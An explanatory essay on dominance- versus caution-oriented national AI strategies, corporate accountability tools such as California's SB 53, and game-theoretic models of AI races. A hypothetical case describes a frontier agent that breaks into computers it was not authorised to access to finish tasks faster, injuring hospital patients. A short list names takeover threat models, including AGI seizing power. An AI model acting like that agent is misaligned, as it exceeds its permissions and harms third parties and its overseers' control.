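# National AI strategies: seeking dominance, exercising caution, and holding companies accountable

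## What are dominance-oriented and caution-oriented AI strategies?

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what artificial intelligence should do for the country, what the government will pay for, and what it will ask of the companies that build AI systems. Most governments promise growth, security and safety, so their strategies differ mainly in which aim they put first when two conflict.

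A dominance-oriented strategy is a national AI policy whose main aim is to lead other countries in AI. Officials who follow one judge a rule by whether it slows progress toward that aim. A caution-oriented strategy puts preventing harm first and accepts slower progress in order to do so. The two strategies are opposite ends of a scale, and governments fall somewhere along it.

The United States has stated the aim of dominance most bluntly. President Donald Trump's 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" framework. Trump reasoned that the country is in a race with adversaries and that its companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's main strategy document, lists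 removing red tape first among its measures. Later in the list are research on controlling AI systems and work on evaluating them, so even this strategy includes some caution.

The European Union is near the cautious end. The stated purpose of its AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 1*, includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. China is harder to place. In its 2017 development plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" and make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, but it also told officials to minimise risk and keep AI safe and controllable.

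A government may be racing to lead in AI even if its officials never mention a race. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI’s Great Power Paradox*, Emmie Hine observes that Chinese officials talk less openly about racing than American officials do and more often use the language of cooperation. She attributes this to both conviction and diplomacy.

### How fast, and how much to demand

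The scale also obscures the difference between how fast a government wants AI built and how much it demands of the companies that build it. People understandably conflate the two, because safety tests can delay sales. But a government can speed AI up in many ways without changing companies' duties, such as paying for computing power, approving power stations, training engineers or buying AI for its own offices. It can do all of these while still demanding a great deal of companies.

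Taken separately, the two questions give four combinations.

**Fast, with few demands.** This is the policy in Trump's order: lead the world, and keep the national rules light.

China's AI strategy combines speed with many demands. Its current five-year plan, in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, promotes AI in industry, science, consumer goods and public services while strengthening systems for registering algorithms and assessing their security. Planners also intend to explore rules on who is liable among developers, operators and users. A policy document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets an ambitious target of more than 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2030. The five-year plan is vaguer about safety. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviewed all 30 mentions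 of AI in the plan and found only three concrete risks: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

The EU is near the caution end of the scale, but it wants a place in this group too. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the European Commission says the race is "far from over" and aims to mobilise 200 billion euros of investment. Part of that would go to up to five computing sites with over 100,000 advanced processors each. The Commission counts the AI Act's single set of safety rules among Europe's strengths, though it also wants to make compliance easier.

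No major AI power has adopted a **slow strategy with many demands**, but some US legislators have proposed one. The Ban Superintelligence Act would make companies get a permit from a new federal department before working on "advanced" AI, and the head of that department would decide what counts as advanced (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

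A country can slow AI development within its borders without being careful about AI. For example, it might refuse permits for data centres to protect its electricity supply but have no rules about AI models. Companies would build little there, but they could still sell the country models built elsewhere without having to test them or report on them to anyone.

### The instruments of accountability

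Corporate accountability is a company's duty to disclose what it does, answer for it to someone outside the company, and bear consequences when it causes harm. Governments create this duty with a few legal tools. Some are advance rules, which a company must meet before or while it offers a system. Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, applies after the harm occurs.

| Instrument | What it means for the company | Who can enforce it | Before or after harm |
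|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | It publishes its safety plans and test results | A regulator or attorney general | Before |
| Outside testing | Independent experts examine the system | A regulator, where the law requires tests | Mostly before |
| Licensing | It needs permission to build or release | The licensing agency | Before |
| Whistleblower protection | It may not silence or punish staff who report danger | The employee, in court | Either |
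| Incident reporting | It tells officials when something goes wrong | A regulator or attorney general | After, but before a repeat |
| Fines | It pays the state for breaking a duty | A regulator or attorney general, often through a court | After a breach, with or without harm |
| Liability in court | It pays the people it has harmed | The injured people | After |

Several of these appear together in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), passed in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law made California the first US state with a statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because that group keeps changing and officials need a test they can check, California set a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations used in training,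 including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks as well.

A hypothetical case illustrates what each instrument can do. Corvane, a large Californian company, has trained a frontier model that works as an agent. Two months before launch, an engineer on its safety team notices that the model sometimes breaks into computers nobody told it to access, because that is the quickest way to finish a job. Corvane releases the model anyway. A hospital group then uses the agent to clean up its software. While unsupervised, the agent breaks into a supplier's network, drug-dispensing machines fail, and sixty patients suffer serious injuries.

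Under SB 53, Corvane must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it releases the new model, it must also publish a summary of the model's risk assessments. It may black out trade secrets, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A candid report might have deterred the hospitals. The weakness is that Corvane chooses which assessments to run under its own framework, so if it never tested for break-ins, it has little to summarise.

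Outside testing addresses that weakness, since people with no stake in the launch may test what the company did not. California's rules on this are mild. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and report how much they were involved, but it could apparently comply by reporting that they were not involved at all. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by voluntary agreement.

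Of the instruments listed, only licensing requires companies to get official permission before going ahead. Wilkins reports that under the Ban Superintelligence Act, companies would have to open their data centres and computer systems to the department, and the worst offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, also applies the word "licensing" to a looser arrangement, a federal review framework whose text the administration had not published by October 2026. Even a strict licence would have protected the sixty patients only if somebody had found the break-ins first, and a licensing office with poor tests would have missed them and granted the licence.

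Whistleblower protection matters because the engineer did find them. SB 53 protects certain employees who report such a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial or that the company has broken the law. Corvane may not retaliate and must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who sues over a violation and wins can recover legal fees. These protections do not cover reports to a newspaper.

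After the harm occurs, Corvane has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's thresholds for catastrophic risk include serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident, so sixty seriously injured patients would be enough. With forty, the duty to report would probably depend on whether the episode counted as a loss of control over the model, for which the law sets no minimum number of injuries. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so other hospitals might not learn what happened.

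The Attorney General pursues fines for breaches of these duties. If Corvane hid its test results or reported late, it faces a civil penalty. If it published honestly, followed its own framework and reported on day 14, it owes no penalty under SB 53, no matter how badly patients were harmed. The state can also penalise a company for a breach when its model has hurt nobody.

### Liability, and why promises are weaker

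The patients must go to court for compensation. In a negligence claim, they would argue that Corvane failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. The engineer's warning would be powerful evidence because it shows that Corvane could foresee the danger. In a product liability claim, they would try to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured them. Under strict product liability, they would not have to prove that the maker was careless. Lawyers disagree about how well product liability fits AI, including whether a model is a "product" at all. Corvane would also blame the hospital group for leaving the agent unsupervised, and a court might split the damages between them.

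Liability covers harms that rules set in advance miss. If a chatbot gives one person disastrous medical advice, that person can still sue, even though the harm falls far below California's thresholds for catastrophic harm. But a lawsuit starts only after the injury, may take years, and is worth little if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Liability can make a company more careful beforehand, but only if its managers expect to lose in court.

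Companies also make voluntary commitments, and several leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged these efforts but found the resulting reports too uneven to protect the public. Voluntary commitments are weak because the company that makes them can also withdraw them. Corvane could pledge outside testing in January and drop the pledge in June, a week before launch. No regulator could hold it to the original pledge, and a rival that had promised nothing would lose no time to testing. A public promise has some legal force, since consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers, but a company can usually avoid legal trouble by withdrawing the promise before breaking it.

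Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework and is then legally required to comply with it. The company can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Who gets to make the rules

In the United States, federal law can displace state laws, which is called preemption, and this could remove SB 53 altogether. A president cannot cancel a state law alone, so Trump's order in the Federal Register directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws, with exceptions that include child safety.

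If Congress preempts state AI laws, it could replace fifty sets of rules with one demanding set or with almost nothing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state AI laws, but in exchange for a duty of care on AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The wording of a preemption clause could matter most to people like Corvane's sixty patients. Negligence and product liability are mainly matters of state law in the United States, so a broad clause could take away the patients' lawsuit along with California's reporting rules.

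In principle, then, a government can move quickly to seek AI dominance while still exercising caution and holding companies accountable. It is much less clear whether it can keep doing so when a rival is close behind.

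## What are the arguments for dominance first and for caution first?

Both camps say they are protecting national security, but they disagree about how a government should respond to a close rival. Supporters of dominance first think it can place few burdens on its own companies, while supporters of caution first think firm rules become more necessary because frightened competitors take risks they would otherwise avoid.

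### The case for putting dominance first

Most advocates of this case are American and have China in mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will largely decide which countries have economic and military power.
2. China will keep developing AI as fast as it can, whatever the United States does.
3. The country that leads in AI will set the standards that everyone else has to live with.
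4. Burdens on American companies slow them down and so help China.

Therefore, the United States should make leading its first aim and keep the burdens on its companies light.

American Global Strategies, an advisory firm that draws on the experience of former senior US officials, makes the fullest case for putting dominance first in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. The firm argues that AI matters more than earlier breakthroughs such as nuclear weapons because a country can build it into everything from finance to logistics to intelligence analysis. In war, commanders who can combine sensor data, satellite images and public sources faster than the enemy would have a decisive advantage. In peacetime, a country that fell behind would depend on foreign technology suppliers, who could put pressure on it.

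In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal, who studies technology and security at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops. He does not assume that AI will surpass people in every field. But he warns that if advanced models can speed up AI research itself, the middle-ranking AI powers may never catch up with the leaders.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of dominance commonly say China would race anyway, which would make diplomacy pointless. They tend to assert this rather than argue for it. Even people who worry a great deal about AI say it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security within two or three years. In the same testimony, which Gilad Abiri (2025) quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he argued that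 an American pause would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. If Amodei is right, American restraint would change who built a dangerous system first but would not prevent it from being built.

The premise about standards rests partly on commerce. American Global Strategies notes that Chinese companies offer capable models for free and that Beijing promotes Chinese technology in developing countries through its Digital Silk Road programme. A government that builds its public services on Chinese chips, cloud computing and models may end up adopting Chinese technical standards too. The firm fears that Beijing would also export its methods of surveillance and censorship. The argument for dominance assumes, as this fear implies, that a world led by China would be much worse than one led by the United States.

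Vice President JD Vance argued against burdensome AI regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the audience. He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and gave the EU's data protection law as an example. He said small companies face endless legal costs under it, and some block European users.

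Vance credited America's "open regulatory environment" with attracting investment, and predicted that the United States would receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028. The forecast is weak evidence that the regulatory environment attracts investment, because American companies can also raise money far more easily than European ones.

When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri). American Global Strategies argues that if all fifty states write their own rules, companies will spend more time on compliance than on products. The firm also describes Chinese industries as very lightly regulated, but Beijing requires AI services to register and undergo security assessments.

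One of Vance's arguments, which does not depend on China, is that the loudest demands for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market. When a giant company asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. A large company can afford a compliance department, but a start-up with six employees may not.

Advocates of dominance can also argue that faster AI development would bring benefits sooner and help safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before opposing it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. If AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, delay would mean more deaths and less wealth. Researchers may also need very capable models, both to study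 and to use as assistants, to learn how to make such models safe. In that case, slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

Supporters of dominance disagree about whether to slow China down. Vance promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and to stop adversaries from acquiring threatening capabilities. American Global Strategies thinks that broad limits on chip exports encourage China to make its own chips, and that the United States should focus on selling more technology abroad.

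### The case for putting caution first

Supporters of caution come from law, philosophy and campaigning on corporate power, and they don't all worry about the same dangers. Combined, their strongest argument is this:

1. AI can cause serious harm far from the country that built it.
2. AI companies do not bear the full cost of that harm, so they take more risk than the public would accept.
3. Some of the harm is permanent, so neither compensation nor later repairs can make up for it.
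4. When one country races, its rivals have more reason to race too.

Therefore, governments should put preventing harm first, even if this slows their own companies.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, groups the dangers by when they might arrive: cyberattacks and mass disinformation first, then AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. All of these could cross borders, and so can the models. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, developers elsewhere built many new models from it.

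The premise about borders also supports an argument for dominance. If a careless Chinese company can harm Americans, American rules only partly protect them. Caution at home therefore works much better alongside agreements with rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, as the alternative to racing.

The premise about costs is standard economics. A company that releases a model early keeps the extra profit, while strangers suffer most of any harm the model causes. The hypothetical Corvane could probably compensate its sixty injured patients but could not compensate the victims of a pandemic. Bankruptcy limits what its owners can lose, so beyond a certain point a worse disaster would not cost them more.

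The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, thinks the race makes this problem worse. It argues that the idea of an arms race with China brings American AI companies government support, lets them portray demands for accountability as harmful to the nation, and makes them seem too strategically important to fail. Managers who expect the state to rescue their company have even less reason to be careful.

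Vance's warning that regulation can favor incumbents is a fair objection to some rules, but legislators can write rules that avoid this problem. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, so a start-up with six employees would not face them.

Permanent harm is the main concern of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad, and they describe five such risks:

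- AGI with goals of its own takes power from humans.
- A person or group uses obedient AGI to seize world power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions weaken one part of society after another until they collapse together.
- Competition pushes people to hand over decisions to AI bit by bit, until they no longer control their institutions.

Safety engineers mostly work on making AI do what its designers intend. Even if they fully succeeded, they would remove only the danger of AGI with its own goals. Reducing the other risks also requires passing laws, negotiating treaties and holding public debate, which take time and are hard to do in secret. Racing leaves less time for this work and gives companies and governments more reason for secrecy.

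Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply to the argument that speed helps safety research. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. Much of their work is also testing whether models are dangerous, and a bad result is useful only if somebody is willing to stop development. This is a good reply, but it depends on spending on safety research not rising enough to make up for the lost time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that spending to fall, because competitors would put their people and computers to work on making models more capable.

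### Does racing provoke racing?

The idea that one country's racing provokes others to race challenges the dominance camp's claim that China will race anyway. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one, and warns that the talk alone might encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

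Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which disputes the belief that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in AI so large that the winner could dominate everyone else. One of his co-authors, explaining the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, calls the belief a "dangerous fiction" because it misdescribes what China is doing and could become self-fulfilling. American officials who think China is racing towards AGI may loosen rules at home and restrict exports to China. Chinese officials who had been planning something more modest may then conclude that they need to race.

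The evidence that the AGI race with China is a fiction is that Beijing seems more interested in using AI than in building AGI. Transformer's article describes the government's broadest AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, as a programme to spread AI through industry, with no mention of AGI or superintelligence. The current five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. The developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

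However, Transformer acknowledges that the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Abiri, who also opposes deregulation, thinks Chinese leaders do treat AI as a contest for national survival. He quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. These accounts are compatible if China is competing hard over chips and industrial uses without trying to reach AGI first. That would still do little to reassure American military leaders who are worried about drones.

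Evidence that American talk changes Chinese policy is thinner. According to Transformer, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. The story is plausible, but it does not show that any Chinese official changed a decision.

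Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume less than Ó hÉigeartaigh does. They argue that a country should treat its rival's behaviour as something it can influence, even if the rival is tempted to race. They are unsure what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see trust as the central problem. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive imply that the race would be extremely dangerous.

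### What would justify dropping the rules?

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are rivals. He then asks what else would have to be true for a government to gain by abandoning safety rules. His name for the belief that it would gain is the Regulation Sacrifice. As he describes it, a believer thinks every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight in the near term. The government should win first and tidy up later. According to Abiri, this makes sense only if three premises all hold:

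1. **The lead lasts.** A burst of speed produces an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. **Rules cost meaningful speed.** Testing, licensing and disclosure delay companies enough to matter in the race.
3. **Arriving first brings more security than it costs.** The benefits of leading outweigh the new dangers from hasty, lightly supervised AI.

To see why the lead has to last, suppose a country scraps safety testing and its companies release every model two months sooner. If its rival develops models independently, the country's lead grows by two months. But if the rival catches up by copying released models, it can also start copying two months sooner, so the country has given up its tests without extending its lead.

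Abiri calls the premise about speed the "low drag assumption", which is confusing because it requires the drag from rules to be high. Scrapping safety tests saves little time if engineers can run them while colleagues finish the product, but scrapping a licence could save a lot if the licensing office takes a year to answer letters.

Whether a lead in AI makes a country safer depends on what the country can do with it. A lead of a few months might be enough to repair weaknesses in the electricity grid before an enemy can exploit them. But rushing to release an AI system to gain that lead might also give criminals a tool for attacking the grid.

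Abiri thinks all three premises are false. He points to shrinking gaps between American and Chinese test scores, and to industries in which well-designed rules helped companies. But he concedes that badly designed rules do slow companies down, and that giving up oversight might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as breakthroughs in defence.

### Are the three premises fair to the dominance camp?

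They are fair to somebody who wants to abandon safety rules altogether, but few of the people quoted above say they want that. Hodges (2025) reports in an opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, that Vance also told the Paris summit he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". American Global Strategies writes that regulations "will be important" and proposes a federal framework alongside a five-to-ten-year pause on conflicting state rules. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Joe Biden insisted both that America must lead China in AI and that AI needed safeguards.

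Segal also wants to preserve the American lead, through strong relationships with AI companies and regulation that supports innovation. But he worries that these companies understand their technology better than regulators do and are starting to rival states in power. He wants a predictable balance between companies and states, and cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons as evidence that none exists. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while US forces were still using its model.

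Someone who wants both dominance and some rules can apply Abiri's premises to each rule separately. Reporting a serious incident takes a company a few hours of paperwork, so a duty to report could be worth keeping even if leads last for decades. A year-long licensing process would need to prevent a lot of harm to justify the delay.

Some arguments for dominance also don't require a lasting lead. American Global Strategies calls the AI race "a marathon, not a sprint". On this view, the United States has to keep renewing its lead because each one is short, and the main danger is being behind when a crisis comes. Abiri's supporters could answer that short leads also make caution less risky, since a safety rule that delays the United States by a few months is less frightening if China can stay ahead for only a few months. That answer fails if AI starts to improve itself so quickly that a small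 lead becomes permanent.

Some reasons for light rules don't involve national security. Vance thinks regulation eliminates jobs and protects big companies from competition, which would be reasons to avoid it even if China had no AI industry.

Still, some policymakers do make the argument Abiri criticizes. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that without a ban the United States would lose to China. American Global Strategies says regulation "should not come at the expense of innovation". Read literally, that would rule out any safety rule that slows companies at all, however much harm it prevented. An official who sincerely believed in safety but followed this principle would end up close to the Regulation Sacrifice.

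Critics of racing can also argue against a race that some officials don't think they are in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize a race to AGI in which the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Transformer reports that several of Trump's officials and advisers doubt AGI is near, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". This is a competition for customers, which may never end. *Beyond the Space Race*, by Scott, makes a similar point about AI in general, contrasting its continuous development with the Moon landing. Warnings about AGI takeover will not persuade officials who don't expect AGI, but those officials still have to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

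### The factual disagreements

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to avoid living under Chinese leadership. Much of the rest is about facts:

| Question | Typical dominance-first answer | Typical caution-first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would China race if the United States slowed down? | Yes, whatever Washington does | Not necessarily, and Washington can influence it |
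| How long does a lead last? | Long enough to matter, or the country can keep renewing it | A few months, because rivals copy and catch up |
| How much speed do safety rules cost? | Enough to help China | Little, if legislators design them well |
| Does leading make a country safer? | Yes, because AI decides military power | Not if it gets there by releasing dangerous systems |
| Does faster development help safety research? | Yes, because researchers need advanced models | No, because they have less time to study each one |
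| Who gains most from safety rules? | Often the largest companies | The public, which otherwise pays for the harm |

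## Why would a race lead states to accept less safety?

Supporters of caution claim that racing makes governments take risks they would otherwise refuse. The usual explanation comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A government that understands the danger and wants to avoid disaster may still cut back on safety, because a careful country can lose to a less careful one.

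The simplest model of a race is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this game to present the argument for racing to AGI before objecting to that argument. According to the argument, the United States and China each do better by racing, whether or not the other races. But a game with only two choices cannot show how much safety a country would give up, or when it would give up none.

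### A model with degrees of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree. In its model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI.

- Each team has a fixed capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
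- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' AI has no effect.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

Enmity (e) runs from 0 to 1. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government that would dislike its rival winning, but could tolerate it, might be around 0.5.

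In the model, precautions hurt a team only by setting it back against its rivals. A team with no rivals would therefore choose total safety, so all the danger in the model comes from competition.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. Armstrong and his co-authors give the leader's safety as:

**s = min(1, D/e)**

They say little about where this comes from, but it follows from the choice facing the team behind:

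1. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by being less safe than the leader. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard must go just below s − D.
2. If it does, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − D to the laggard.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s. The laggard values that at (1 − e) × s.
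4. Overtaking pays only if s − D is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader can raise its safety as far as D/e, the gap divided by the enmity, and still win. If it goes any higher, the laggard will skimp on safety and overtake it. When the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be totally safe and still win.

For example, if D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Standing aside is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 for standing aside.

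*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a more general model. It also gives the laggard's safety as (1 − e) times the leader's, or 0.2 in this example.

Both teams do badly here. If the leader could choose total safety and still win, the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader instead of 0.4, and 0.5 to the laggard instead of 0.2. But if the leader did this alone, the laggard would overtake it. If the laggard could bind itself to a higher safety level, the leader could raise its own safety by the same amount and stay ahead. In this model, then, a leading country can't make the laggard more cautious by setting an example.

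The model is useful for showing that safety falls as the gap narrows or enmity grows. Its 60% figure is not a forecast, since nobody can measure enmity or put capability and safety on a common scale. Still, governments might accept very bad odds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

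The result depends heavily on the assumptions that precautions slow development and that the winner takes everything. These closely resemble two of the premises that Abiri thinks a government needs before it can justify dropping its safety rules. The greater the delay that advocates of dominance expect from precautions, the stronger their case for light rules, but also the more dangerous the race they want to run. Supporters of caution have a milder version of this problem. If good safety rules barely slow development, as many of them say, racing gives companies little reason to skip precautions.

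### When the closest competitor is at home

In the United States, companies rather than the government build frontier models, and a company's closest competitor may be in the same country. The following example extends Armstrong and his co-authors' model and is not in their paper.

Suppose Corvane, the hypothetical Californian company, leads the world. A foreign rival is 0.2 behind it, as before, but a second American company is only 0.05 behind. Enmity between all the teams is 0.5. In the model, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the team in second place, so Corvane now chooses a safety level of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The second American company alone raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 90%.

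The US government could reverse this increase without negotiating with anyone. If it required a safety level of at least 0.4 from both American companies, the second company could no longer undercut Corvane. The foreign rival still could, but it would gain nothing from undercutting, and Corvane would win with a safety level of 0.4.

A stricter rule has different results, because it binds Corvane but not the foreign rival:

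| Minimum safety for American companies | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Corvane | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | Corvane | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | Foreign rival | Just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
| 1 | Foreign rival | Just under 0.8 | Just over 20% |

A minimum of 0.5 is the kind of rule that advocates of dominance fear, because the United States loses the race and the world is in more danger than under the milder rule. The strictest rule, however, produces the least danger. The foreign rival wins, but only has to reduce its safety slightly. To an American with an enmity of 0.5, this outcome is worth almost 0.4, about the same as winning under the milder rule. An American who minded losing more would find it much worse, while a neutral country would strongly prefer it. This assumes that the rival knows what American law requires and reduces its safety no more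 than it needs to.

In this example, some domestic rules reduce danger without giving up the lead, while others give up the lead and increase the danger, so it supports neither side's slogan. To tell the two kinds of rule apart, a regulator would have to measure roughly how far behind foreign competitors are. It would also be sensible to leave a margin for error.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between companies. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each one puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

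They also find that above a critical number of companies, each company keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in a UChicago Harris article (2026). If another company causes a catastrophe, a company that stayed out of the race suffers it too, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about AGI races in general. A shared catastrophe harms everyone whoever causes it, so that harm cancels out when each side compares racing with letting the other side go first, and only the fear of coming second remains.

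This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a catastrophe cancels out of a competitor's decision only if it is equally likely whether or not that competitor joins the race. A large company that left the race, or a country that slowed down, would probably change the odds for everybody. In Armstrong et al.'s model, the shared harm of a catastrophe does restrain the competitor that is behind, which is why that competitor sometimes lets the leader win.

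Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are also more hopeful about unilateral caution. They find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. The commitment would have to be hard to withdraw, unlike most of the voluntary promises AI companies make. The model also implies that companies may sincerely want industry-wide rules, which would relieve the pressure on each of them to keep up. This is another possible explanation for why big companies ask for regulation, besides Vance's suspicion that they want to hurt small ones.

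In the same model, limiting companies' computing power, as is often proposed, does not always improve safety. When there are few competitors, giving each of them more resources can make AGI safer, because they can then move quickly and still take precautions. A cautious, publicly funded AI project could also help by encouraging private companies to be more careful. A government that acted on these findings might allow a few large companies to dominate the industry, which would make them harder to hold accountable. The model is also about companies, whereas countries can't merge to reduce the number of competitors, and no government above them can limit their resources.

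### Luck and secrecy

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. This makes close races extremely dangerous, since two equally capable teams would keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until neither took any precautions. Real research, however, involves luck, and a team slightly behind may still make the discovery first.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. They call a state's capability minus its safety its performance, k. The first of two states wins with this probability:

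**exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))**

Here m measures how decisive the race is, or how reliably better performance wins it. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, that state wins about 52% of the time when m = 1, 73% when m = 10, and more than 99% when m = 50.

Luck can make a race much safer, because states are less tempted to cut corners when doing so may not bring victory. In the original model, two equally capable states with an enmity of 0.5 would drop all precautions and make disaster certain. For the same states, the equations with luck imply a safety level of 0.4 when m = 10, and total safety when m is 4 or less. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

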